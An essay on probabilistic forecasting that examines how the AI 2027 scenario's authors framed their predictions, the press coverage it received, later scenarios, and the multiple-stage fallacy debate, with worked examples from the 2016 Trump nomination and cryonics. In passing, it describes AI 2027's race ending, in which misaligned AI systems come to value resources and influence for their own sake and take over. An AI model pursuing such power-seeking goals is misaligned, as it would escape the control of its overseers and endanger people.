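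In a later note, Kokotajlo wrote that his median for advanced AI had been about 2029 at the time. His unfinished draft for 2027 had AI systems taking over the world, but he published only the years up to 2026. Many readers who expected such systems to be more than 20 years away apparently considered the story roughly right, and he thought they had missed where it was heading. He described the trends behind the forecast as a skeleton and the story as "flesh on those bones". Marcus worries that vivid details make a core outcome too convincing, but if Kokotajlo read his audience correctly, the details here seemed so reasonable that people overlooked the core outcome.

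### What the authors claimed for *AI 2027*

The foreword to *AI 2027* makes claims of very different strength. Kokotajlo and colleagues predict, without qualification, that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They call the scenario their "best guess" about what that might look like, but also "one of many possible futures", a limitation they accept in order to be concrete. They say their task is impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war that starts in 2027. They still think it is worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to play through a conflict over Taiwan.

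"Best guess" and "one of many possible futures" are compatible, though the second can sound like a retreat from the first. The best guess for the total of two dice is seven, and it is wrong five times in six. If there were thousands of possible totals, the best guess would nearly always be wrong, but it would still be the best guess. On this reading, the authors were applying the 2021 standard again.

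The foreword to *AI 2027* states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and denies that the scenario is a recommendation. Its authors wrote that "sticking our necks out" would let people check years later who had been right, and they planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes to the best alternative scenarios. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people. A story meant only to show that a danger was conceivable would not need any of this.

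The year 2027 falls between a firm prediction and an illustration. In the note they added on 22 November 2025, the authors say that they don't know exactly when anyone will build AGI, that 2027 was their most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander was blunter in his Astral Codex Ten post in April. He asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered, "Sort of no". He called the story an 80th percentile fast scenario, a pace that the team did not "feel safe ruling out".

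These two descriptions are compatible, but they reflect different people's views. The "most likely year" description was Kokotajlo's view, while Alexander was speaking for the whole team. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 at publication. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely. That may be a modest claim for someone with a median of 2031, since even the most likely year in a forecast spread over many years can have a probability of only about 10%.

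In his fullest account of the story, Lifland says the team wanted it to be "as plausible as possible" at the level of detail they had chosen. They tried to write what they thought most likely on the largest questions, including the timing, how far the government would get involved, and whether the AI systems would be misaligned, meaning that they would have goals their makers did not intend. The team then filled in specifics they knew to be unlikely.

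Lifland's main example is the goals of the AI systems. The authors did not know what goals such systems would have, so they wrote out several hypotheses, which became a research supplement, and put the most likely one into the story. In that hypothesis, the systems come to value things that help with almost any goal, such as resources and influence, for their own sake. Lifland couldn't remember the exact figure but thought they had given this hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Any single answer would have had a low probability, because an AI system might have many different goals.

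The authors therefore attached different degrees of confidence to different parts of the scenario:

| Part of the scenario | What the authors claimed for it |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI matters more than the Industrial Revolution did | A plain prediction for the next decade |
| AI systems become misaligned and the government gets involved | The most likely course, in broad outline |
| Runaway AI progress begins in 2027 | Kokotajlo's most likely year and close to it for the others, with later medians |
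| Events move at least as fast as in the story | Roughly a one in five chance, on Alexander's description |
| The AI systems have the particular goals in the story | The likeliest of several hypotheses, at perhaps 10% or 20% |
| OpenBrain has a particular kind of contract with the Department of Defense | One concrete option, in which they had little confidence |

Defending *AI 2027* as "only a scenario" gives up claims that the authors made. If 2027 passes without the milestone, that should count against Kokotajlo's forecast, but not by much. Suppose he gave the milestone a 20% chance of arriving that year and a sceptic gave it 2%. He then gave an 80% chance that it wouldn't arrive, and the sceptic 98%, so the miss favours the sceptic by only about 1.2 to 1. Against a forecaster who had been 90% sure of 2027, the ratio would be nearly 10 to 1.

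The slowdown ending makes a different kind of claim. It is a guess about how things might go well, and the authors thought the race ending more likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the race ending by working forwards, without trying to reach any particular result. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they wanted a more hopeful one. Lifland describes this as asking what success would look like, assuming it happens, which is closer to the backwards method Kokotajlo criticised in 2021. The authors spent some time on a version in which people have more than two or three months to make AI safe, but they couldn't find one that seemed realistic. Lifland agreed with the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that humanity is luckier in the published ending than it should expect to be.

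Practical constraints also limited the story's predictive accuracy. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, before Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028. The team could easily adjust the story's figures for computing power, but moving the main events took much more work. The supplements on timing came late in the project and, according to Lifland, mostly explain the team's reasoning, so the team did not calculate the date first and then write a story around it.

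### Why the likeliest events make too quiet a story

A writer who wants a plausible story might simply choose the most likely event for each month. Lifland explained why this fails. Suppose that every month has a 3% chance of some drastic surprise. An ordinary month is always the better bet, at 97%, so the writer never includes a surprise. But if the months are independent, the chance that 24 in a row pass without one is:

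0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48

A surprise during the two years is therefore slightly more likely than not, though very unlikely in any given month. *AI 2027* covers about 60 months, from mid-2025 to mid-2030, and over that period the chance of no surprise falls to about 16%. If there are five independent kinds of surprise, such as a war or a financial crash, each with a 3% chance per month, the chance of avoiding all of them for even two years is only about 2.6%.

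Yet the uneventful story remains more likely than any particular eventful one. If the writer puts a single surprise in the ninth month and keeps the other 23 ordinary, the probability is 0.03 × 0.97²³, or about 1.5%. This story is 32 times less likely than the uneventful one, even though most two-year periods contain at least one surprise. The surprise could come in any month, and the writer has to choose one.

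"As plausible as possible" can therefore mean either the most probable sequence of events or a sequence with a realistic amount of upheaval. Kokotajlo's 2021 test, taken literally, favours the most probable sequence, because any story with a surprise in March would be just as detailed and clearly more plausible with an ordinary March. Lifland wanted to avoid a story in which too little happens, but he said the team never worked out exactly what it was aiming for. In hindsight he thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few wild events, though he also recognised that each one added would give critics something very unlikely to point at.

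A critic who correctly says that a drastic event in a scenario is unlikely could still be wrong about the story, because the event may stand for the claim that something equally drastic will happen. Removing it would then make the story a less realistic picture of how much happens in five years. Readers can't tell which events have this role unless the author says so.

Leaving out surprises can also affect the date. Suppose that each surprise in Lifland's example would delay AI progress by a year. Over 24 months the average delay would be 24 × 0.03 × 12, or nearly nine months, and a story made of the most likely version of each month would include none of it. Some surprises would speed AI up, such as the discovery of a much better training method. But if delays are more common, a story written month by month will tend to reach its core outcome too early, even if the author judges every month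 well.

### The title and the presentation

Most people who have heard of *AI 2027* know its title but have not read its note about modal years. The title gives only a subject and a date, with no sign that the authors thought a later date more likely than not. On the forum LessWrong the scenario had a longer title, *AI 2027: What Superintelligence Looks Like*, but the short form is the one that spread.

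Some critics who share the authors' fears about AI argued that the title attracted attention but damaged credibility. In their view, if 2027 ends without superhuman AI, the public will remember another failed prophecy and ignore the warning, which may also hurt more cautious people working on the same problem. One suggested that setting the story between 2028 and 2030 would still have sounded alarmingly soon and kept it relevant for longer.

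Kokotajlo has since said that his first choice of title was *What 2027 Looks Like*, to match the 2021 story, and that in hindsight *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better. Others defended naming the year, arguing that people who sincerely believe AI could become dangerous so soon should say so prominently, to give others time to act and to let everyone see if they were wrong. A co-author argued that the most likely year is a reasonable choice if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. By Alexander's description, 2027 was inside that range, but the authors were less open than they should have been, because they added the note about the modal year so late.

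Alexander's announcement was also inconsistent. It introduced Kokotajlo as the man who had predicted the previous four years of AI. Alexander wrote, "He got it all right," then took this back in the next paragraph and listed several misses. He hoped the new scenario would either make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible" or get people to say specifically why they disagreed. A critic like Marcus would welcome the specific disagreement, but he objects to making a timeline feel plausible unless the feeling comes from the evidence.

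The press often left out the uncertainty. *Inc.* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". That is wrong even as a summary of the plot, because almost everyone dies in 2030 in the race ending but not in the slowdown ending. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that *Inc.*, the *Mirror* and the *Guardian* had implied that it was confident about 2027. It also said that several outlets had mistaken the default forecast on its new website, which was based on Lifland's estimates, for Kokotajlo's. The website had explained this in a corner of the page, but the group still changed the default to Kokotajlo's estimates.

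The group was right that it had never claimed to be confident about 2027, but it had chosen the title, and the note in the foreword had already been there for weeks when these articles appeared. A commenter under the group's corrections suggested using a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, as intelligence analysts do, so that a word like "likely" always refers to the same range. That might help careful readers but would do little for people who see only a headline.

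Axios' *First look* (2026) loosely but fairly called *AI 2027* "a 2025 report predicting dire outcomes from AI development". The scenario's authors might have preferred a weaker word than "predicting", but they aimed for predictive accuracy and thought the ending in which almost everyone dies was the more likely of the two.

### Other scenarios and their disclaimers

Another scenario received similar treatment despite a much clearer disclaimer. On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which its founder, James van Geelen, had developed with Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028. AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, has fallen 38% from its peak. In the preface, which OODA Loop's *The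 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, Citrini calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". Its stated purpose was to prepare readers for left tail risks, meaning bad and improbable outcomes.

The next day, Lichtenberg's *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (2026), in *Fortune*, called the memo a thought exercise. But it also said that Citrini "forecasts" layoffs and "predicted" the ruin of travel booking sites, and its headline described van Geelen as warning of "the 2028 AI crisis nobody sees coming". Investors also reacted. A commenter on *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a LessWrong discussion of the memo, reported that shares fell 6.6% for the delivery company DoorDash, 5.8% for Mastercard and 7.2% for American Express, all of which the memo mentions. The S&P 500 fell about 1%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore*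 (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*. By Krugman's account, thousands of Americans panicked over a Martian invasion even though the programme occasionally told them it was a drama. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg 2026) describes an equally scornful reply from Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight noted that economists struggle to forecast job growth two months ahead, yet people could apparently infer the destruction of work "with significant certainty from a hypothetical scenario posted on Substack". He also disputed the core outcome with evidence such as an 11% rise in job postings for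 software engineers over a year.

Investors can react to a story they consider very unlikely, so the price falls don't prove that they mistook the memo for a forecast. By a rough calculation, if someone comes to believe that a 38% crash is 3 percentage points more likely than they had thought, their expected loss grows by about 1.1%, which is roughly how far the index fell. But the larger falls for companies named in the memo suggest that some investors treated its examples as information about those firms, even though almost any business that charges for convenience would have fit the plot.

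In an interview a few days later, van Geelen gave the scenario a probability of 10% to 15%, according to a summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). He presumably meant a crisis of this general kind, because a story as specific as the memo, with its exact unemployment rate and share prices, could not be that likely. An investor would have wanted this estimate at the top of the memo, because it is much more informative than "not a prediction", which would be equally true of a scenario with a 40% chance and one with a 0.1% chance.

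The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The group introduces the story, also known as Plan A, as "a recommendation, not a prediction", which reverses the foreword to *AI 2027*. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The group's one claim about probability is that this future is "plausible enough to aim for".

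Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the United States makes only good choices in the story because the authors decided it would, while every other country behaves as they expect it really would. China accepts joint AI regulation because it shares some American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Inspectors then find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, and the plan accounts for the possibility that China secretly uses the rest.

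*AI 2040* is therefore a conditional forecast of what would happen if the United States followed the plan. The plan could still be good advice even if no American president would follow it. But if China would refuse the offer, or if inspectors could find only half the chips, that would count against the advice itself. The scenario narrates the actions it recommends and the results it predicts in the same way, and Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists among the objections to it that it "conflates realistic prediction with aspiration".

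The year in the title is again less firm than it looks. Alexander says that, "just for narrative flow", the story has superintelligence arrive soon after the authors' planned handover of some powers to AI in 2040. He thinks that if the AI systems of that time advised waiting until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should wait. A commenter under the announcement argued more broadly that the story assumes political leaders will see AI much as AI safety researchers do by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that the American government will take over the AI companies. The commenter asked the authors to at least list the political assumptions the plan relies on.

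The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, had done something like this in 2025 with *The future of AI*, which offers five scenarios with two endings each and includes a section of assumptions for every scenario. In "Plateau", developers run out of high-quality data, AI agents keep losing track of long tasks, and investors lose interest. Readers who doubt the scenario can see which assumption they reject without having to work it out from the plot. "Plateau" is also the kind of alternative that Marcus found missing from *AI 2027*, although in one of the scenario's endings a huge training run succeeds and the plateau is over.

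CFG describes its scenarios as "not predictive". To choose them, its researchers reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of the whole AI research process. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest into a few types. This method separates the core of each scenario from its incidental details better than a single story can, because the core is the answers to the nine questions and everything else is there to make the scenario readable.

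The method also means that readers should not treat the scenarios as equally likely, or take the share of endings in which something happens as its probability. CFG left out futures in which anyone can freely download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse are more useful to policymakers. Counting endings would therefore overestimate the probability of widespread misuse.

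Even CFG makes some predictions. One of its main conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", because existing AI could already change work and culture a great deal if enough people adopted it. That may well be true, but the evidence has to come from what existing AI can do. CFG's omission of a non-disruptive scenario isn't further evidence, since its researchers chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought.

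## The argument that multiplying stages understates likelihood

A reader who distrusts detailed stories might instead list the things that must happen before the core outcome can occur, give each one a probability, and multiply. Yudkowsky, who had warned about burdensome details in 2007, argued in 2016 that this method can make almost anything look improbable. He first called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", since people may commit it while trying to avoid the conjunction fallacy, but renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy after a reader pointed out a problem with the first name.

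His main example was a forecast from August 2015, when Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president.

### Silver's six stages

Silver's article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", described six stages that Trump would have to survive. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the dispute, gives their names as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance at each, which gives:

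0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, or about 2%

By the middle of March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. At 50% each, the remaining two would have left him with a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Prices in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, implied a chance about three times as high. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday’s primaries*, put it at 74% at the start of 15 March, when five states voted, and at 80% by the end of the day.

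Yudkowsky objected to Silver's implied estimate that Trump, after surviving four stages, would have only a 25% chance of surviving the last two. People betting on the race in March disagreed with that estimate. Yudkowsky did not argue that Trump's win proved Silver wrong. Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, and Yudkowsky granted that a low estimate in 2015 "might not have been crazy".

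The comparison is weaker than it looks because market prices moved a lot that spring. Athavaley (2016), in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*, reported that Trump's price on the PredictIt market fell from 67% to 44% in the week to 1 April. Good Authority's *Here's what prediction markets think about the Wisconsin results* (2016) put his chance across several markets at 50% after he lost Wisconsin a few days later. These prices are all well above 25%, but Yudkowsky happened to write when the contrast was near its sharpest.

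Silver's 25% was also an average over every way Trump could have survived four stages, including some in which he barely got through. Trump may have been in unusually good shape by March 2016. But if 75% was the right estimate for a candidate in that position, an average of 25% means he could have been that strong in at most a third of the cases, even if he had no chance in the others. A fraction that small is hard to believe for a candidate who had outlasted most of a field of 17.

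### How Silver explained the error

In *Donald Trump's Success Stumps Analytics Whiz Nate Silver*, Darrow (2016) reported that Silver, speaking at a conference in March, named three assumptions behind his team's early forecast. The team had thought that Trump's support came from his enormous share of news coverage, that he was a factional candidate who would stall at 20% to 30% of the vote, and that the Republican establishment would stop him. Silver called the last assumption "mostly wrong", because the party had been too disorganised to do much early on.

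All three assumptions apply to several stages. A party too disorganised to stop Trump in the winter would probably struggle to stop him in the spring, and a candidate who broke through a supposed 30% ceiling in one state could do the same in the next. So if Trump passed the early stages, there was reason to doubt the assumptions that made the later ones look hard.

Silver raised his estimate as the race went on. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, gives it as 12% or 13% in early January. At least four of the six stages were still to come, and four even bets would have given Trump only about a 6% chance, so by then Silver must have thought his chances at the remaining stages were better than even, on average. Yet in December, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'*, Silver had added a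 note to the original article saying the most difficult hurdles were still ahead.

His fullest account came in May, once Trump's remaining rivals had dropped out. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* quotes him as writing, "We didn't just get unlucky." He thought most of the problem may have been the lack of a statistical model. FiveThirtyEight had turned what he called "subjective odds" into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. He also thought there had been too few comparable candidates to justify such a low number, although he warned that it is hard to judge a probabilistic forecast from one surprising result.

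Silver suggested that 10% to 12% would have been a better starting estimate. A reader of a rival forecaster's blog explained where this range comes from. Silver had counted six to eight earlier candidates like Trump, all of whom lost. If a forecaster starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, the next candidate's chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 12.5% after six failures and 10% after eight.

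Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, suspected that Silver had picked a number high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. He thought Silver should have trusted the polls, which had pointed to Trump for months. *Did data journalism lose*, on the same site, describes Trump's nomination as "near-inevitable" by early February. That sounds like hindsight, since bettors put his chance below 50% two months later.

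Small changes to the stage probabilities would have been enough to reach the right starting figure, whatever it was. Six stages at 68% each give about 10%, five times Silver's estimate, and few people could say confidently whether a stage of a primary campaign should get 50% or 68%.

### Multiplying unconditional probabilities

Yudkowsky thought the main error was multiplying the stages' unconditional probabilities when the chain rule calls for conditional ones. He suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had just won a string of primaries.

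The error is largest when a single hidden fact affects every stage. Suppose that an outcome takes six steps and that the world may or may not be favourable to it. There is a 30% chance that the world is favourable, in which case each step has a 95% chance of success. Otherwise, each step has only a 30% chance. Within either kind of world the steps are independent, but nobody knows in advance which kind they are in. The probability of any one step, considered alone, is:

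0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.495

A forecaster who considers the steps one at a time will correctly call each of them roughly an even bet. Multiplying the six answers gives 0.495⁶, or about 1.5%. But the true probability that all six succeed is:

0.3 × 0.95⁶ + 0.7 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.2205 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.221

That is about 22%, or 15 times the naive product. Nearly all of it comes from the favourable world, because six successes in a row hardly ever happen in the other one. Going through the steps in order shows where the naive calculation goes astray:

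| Step | Chance that the world is favourable, given the earlier successes | Chance that this step succeeds, given the earlier successes | True chance that all steps so far succeed | Naive product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 58% | 67% | 33.4% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 81% | 83% | 27.6% | 12.1% |
| 4 | 93% | 91% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 23.4% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 99% | 95% | 22.1% | 1.5% |

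Each success brings the outcome closer and is also evidence that the world is favourable. After four successes the world is almost certainly favourable, and the chance that the last two steps both succeed is about 88%. A forecaster still using 49.5% for each step would put that chance at 24.5%, almost the same as the 25% that followed from Silver's stages. This example, which uses invented numbers and so doesn't establish Trump's chances, shows that a forecaster can be right about every step taken separately and still be wrong about the whole by a factor of 15.

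### Imagining a success and learning of one

Yudkowsky recognised that knowing the chain rule, as Silver certainly did, doesn't solve the problem. People still change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Those who only suppose that Trump has won tend to count that stage as passed without revising their other beliefs, whereas seeing him win would also show them how he won, what voters told pollsters and which rivals failed to attack him.

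In the six-step example, suppose a forecaster remembers to condition each step on the success of the earlier ones, and raises the probability of every step after the first from 49.5% to 70%. Even with this seemingly large increase, the product is only about 8%, while the true figure is 22%. To get it right, the forecaster has to ask what they must have been wrong about if the early steps succeeded, and then revise the probabilities of the later steps to match.

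The hidden fact may be that whoever listed the stages understands the subject. Nate Soares made this argument about a report on AI risk by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares reasoned that the future usually surprises people, so if the first one or two stages that somebody named in advance do happen, the thinking behind the whole list was probably "onto something". The later stages then deserve more confidence than they did at the start. This applies best to a list of unusual predictions. If everyone expected the early stages anyway, their success is weak evidence that the person who listed them understands the subject.

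### Another way to the nomination

Multiplying stages also gives too low a probability when some of the stages aren't necessary. Yudkowsky had often seen people ignore alternative routes, but he thought this wasn't critical to Silver's forecast. To explain the 74% market price, he guessed that traders gave Trump about a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and, if he did, an 80% chance of winning at the convention.

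The prices that Rothschild collected point to a different structure. A candidate with a majority of delegates, 1,237 of them, would win on the convention's first ballot. If nobody had a majority, most delegates would be free to switch, and Trump could still win on a later ballot. On the evening of 15 March, traders gave him a 64% chance on the first ballot, and about 44% if there was a second:

0.64 + 0.36 × 0.44 ≈ 0.80

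So a fifth of his chance came from winning after falling short of a majority. By 6 April, the first ballot contributed only 25 percentage points to his chance of winning. He had a 30% chance on later ballots if they took place, which added almost as much.

If "Delegate accumulation" meant winning a majority and "Endgame" meant winning a contested convention, then Trump needed only one of them. With Silver's own 50% for each, his chance after four stages would have been:

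0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The close match with the market price is a coincidence, but replacing "and" with "or" triples the answer without raising Trump's chances at either stage. Silver may have meant something broader by the endgame, such as any attempt by the party to take the nomination away from the leading candidate, in which case Trump did have to survive both stages. Arbital notes that he ultimately won so many delegates that there was no convention fight.

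### Cautious estimates and extra stages

People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. This does little harm to a single estimate, but the harm grows with every stage. The following products assume that each stage gets the same probability, given the earlier ones:

| Probability of each stage | 3 stages | 6 stages | 12 stages | 24 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |
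| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 29% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% | 79% |

A forecaster who never gives a stage more than 80% can't give any 12-stage event more than a 7% chance, whatever the evidence. Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to set their stage probabilities too low. They know that things people call 90% likely often happen less than nine times in ten, so his 90% guess for Trump's delegates would have sounded reckless to them without a market price to back it up.

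Under a repost of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter objected that no particular evidence showed forecasters often make this mistake, and worried more about people who are too sure of flimsy models. Another replied that multiplying stages produces that same excessive certainty. An unjustified 2% is as overconfident as an unjustified 98%, even if each step towards it looked modest. Neither commenter had data on how often the mistake happens, and Yudkowsky's essay gives examples but no count.

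The writer Zack Davis gives an example with 24 stages in an imagined dialogue about whether people can make advanced AI safe. Suppose the correct probability of a claim is 90%, and someone who wants it to look doubtful restates it as 24 smaller claims that must all be true. A listener who gives each one 95% and treats them as independent ends up at 29%. To get back to 90%, the listener would have to give each one about 99.6% (roughly the 24th root of 0.9), and hardly anyone would choose a probability that high 24 times in a row.

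Yet 95% may be a good estimate for each claim. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the world is favourable and all 24 claims are true, and a 10% chance that it is unfavourable and each claim is true only half the time, independently of the rest. Each claim then has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%, while the probability that all 24 are true is almost exactly 90%. The listener would have judged each claim correctly and erred only by treating the claims as independent. The answers alone are not enough to tell whether the listener made this mistake or was too timid about each claim.

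Yudkowsky added that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. Any stage can be split. Winning Iowa, for example, requires running a campaign there, getting on the ballot and turning out supporters. Splitting doesn't change the overall estimate if the forecaster raises the probabilities to match. When one 50% stage becomes two equally likely ones, each should get about 71%. But if someone splits each of Silver's stages in two and still judges every stage to be 50% likely, the estimate for Trump drops from about 2% to 0.02%, with no new information about him.

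Soares proposed checking this by breaking down the opposite conclusion in the same way. For Trump to lose the nomination, somebody else had to win it. One could say this required his opponents to settle on a single rival, the other candidates to withdraw in time, and the rival to beat Trump in the remaining contests. At 50% each, these steps give 12.5%. Added to the 2% for Trump, that leaves more than 85% unaccounted for, although somebody was going to be the nominee. The total is too low because each outcome has been split into steps that must all happen, whereas in Tetlock's scenario exercises the experts' probabilities added up to too much because every future seemed believable. Carlsmith found the idea helpful, but answered that some events do need more things to go right than others.

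### When a low estimate is right

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason by multiplying stages at all, and Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". His diagnosis doesn't support so broad a conclusion. It identifies several ways for the product to come out too low, but each is a mistake in the inputs, and with sound inputs the product is correct, however small it is.

Ignoring dependence between stages can also make the product of their probabilities too high. This would have happened if each victory had frightened Trump's opponents into uniting against him. Silver's December note about the hurdles ahead expressed a similar expectation. He was wrong about that race, but expecting later stages to be harder is not a fallacy.

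The example with six steps can produce a correct estimate as low as Silver's. Keep everything the same, except that the chance of a favourable world is now 2% instead of 30%. The probability that all six steps succeed is:

0.02 × 0.95⁶ + 0.98 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.015

The chance that all six steps succeed is 1.5%, with every dependence taken into account. Each step on its own now has a 31% chance, and multiplying those would give less than 0.1%. If the first four steps succeed, the chance that the last two both succeed rises to about 64%. A forecaster who believed this could consistently have given Trump a 1.5% chance in August 2015 and a 64% chance the following March. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to even odds for Trump's last two stages than to Silver's initial 2%.

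For the same reason, a critic who wants to show that a multiplied estimate is too low has to find a stage that is unnecessary or has the wrong probability given the earlier ones, and then work out how much the total changes. One commenter under the repost complained that the fallacy's name encourages people to dismiss an estimate just because it came from multiplying, since it is unclear whether the fallacy is splitting an event into stages or making particular mistakes with them. At the end of his essay, Yudkowsky cited Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, as an egregious case, but Kaufman replied that he had conditioned his probabilities.

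## The defence of forecasting stage by stage

Kaufman's answer to Yudkowsky, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends his own estimate and the method behind it. He agrees that carelessly multiplying probabilities can make an event look much less likely than it is. But he denies that he was careless, and he thinks splitting a large, uncertain question into steps is usually a good way to forecast.

### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

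Kaufman estimated how likely it was that someone who signed up to be frozen at death would one day be revived, probably as a computer simulation of the scanned brain. He listed what could go wrong and gave each problem a probability, assuming that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For instance, the cryonics company would presumably fail if society collapsed, so his figure for the company's failure assumed that society survives. He had explained this in a footnote, and he wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed it.

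He also tried to imagine what the world would be like if the early steps had succeeded. For example, he gave a low probability to the simulation costing too much to run, because a civilisation that could scan frozen brains would very likely have cheap, powerful computers. Yudkowsky says people rarely revise their probabilities for later steps in this way. Kaufman concedes that it is "really hard" to reason as if one had already watched several surprising things happen, and he counts this as a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

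Kaufman saw only one alternative route worth including. Future doctors might repair the frozen body, but the chemicals that protect it from ice are so toxic that he put the probability of this below 0.1%. Leaving out so small a chance hardly matters if the main route has a probability of several per cent, but it matters more if the main route is nearly as unlikely. Some people who had worked through the steps of cryonics put the odds of success as low as 1:435, or about 0.2%.

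Kaufman admits to one real mistake. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in a later version, which Yudkowsky still considered a trick. Kaufman wanted cryonics to work and was not a sceptic looking for a low number. Before calculating, he set a threshold above which he would sign up.

Splitting the question also showed Kaufman where he and others disagreed, which a single overall percentage from each person would not have revealed. On a bus ride he had several people answer the same list of questions, and their estimates differed most from his on whether current freezing methods preserve everything that matters in the brain. He had become more pessimistic about this after reading an argument about damage to synapses, the connections between brain cells.

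Kaufman's evidence that the method works comes from business. A company can forecast sales from its website by estimating what share of visitors will try the product and what share of those will buy it. If 5% of 10,000 visitors try it and 20% of those buy, the company makes 100 sales. Kaufman says these forecasts do "pretty well", and much better than guessing the final rate directly, though he gives no figures.

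The comparison supports the arithmetic more than it supports guesses about unique events. A company measures the rate for the second step among people who have already taken the first, so the rate is conditional without anyone having to imagine that the first step has happened. The company can also use data from thousands of earlier customers. Silver had a handful of comparable candidates, and someone forecasting superhuman AI has no earlier cases.

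### The objection to the name

A commenter on Davis's dialogue, which contains the example with 24 claims, proposed the name "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares had found real errors, but complained that many people remember the name "multiple stage fallacy" and never look for the errors.

Another commenter there gave an example in which 100 stages do no harm. A jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. Somebody draws 100 beans. Multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times makes it look practically impossible that all of them will be blue. But once the first bean turns out blue, the rest must be blue too:

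P(100 blue beans) = 1/3 × 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1/3

The chain rule gives the right answer, and the wrong answer comes from using 1/3 as the probability at every stage. A critic who objected only to the number of stages would have to reject both calculations, including the correct one.

Critics can also use the name in place of identifying specific errors. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader said it was unhelpful to criticise Kaufman by insinuation, since none of the supposed errors was obvious. The reader's own main disagreement with Kaufman was that he had allowed too much for unlisted problems, which may not be one of the errors Yudkowsky meant. A specific objection like this is useful because its effect can be calculated. If a critic persuades Silver that one of his six stages deserves 80% rather than 50%, his total rises from 1.6% to 2.5%. To raise it to 10%, the critic has to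 find fault with several more stages.

Conditioning on earlier stages does not always raise the probabilities of later ones. The commenter who proposed the "fallacy fallacy" described an AI company that notices and fixes each of three problems only after it has occurred. The company has succeeded three times, but its record suggests that it will also fail to prevent a fourth problem, even one that nobody could survive.

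None of this answers Yudkowsky's practical point. A formula can be true and still give bad results if people can't supply the numbers it needs. Whether they can is a question about human judgement, and psychologists have studied parts of it since the 1970s.

### The same error in reverse

Someone who wants an outcome to look likely can list many routes to it. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one of them works is 1 minus the probability that they all fail:

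P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

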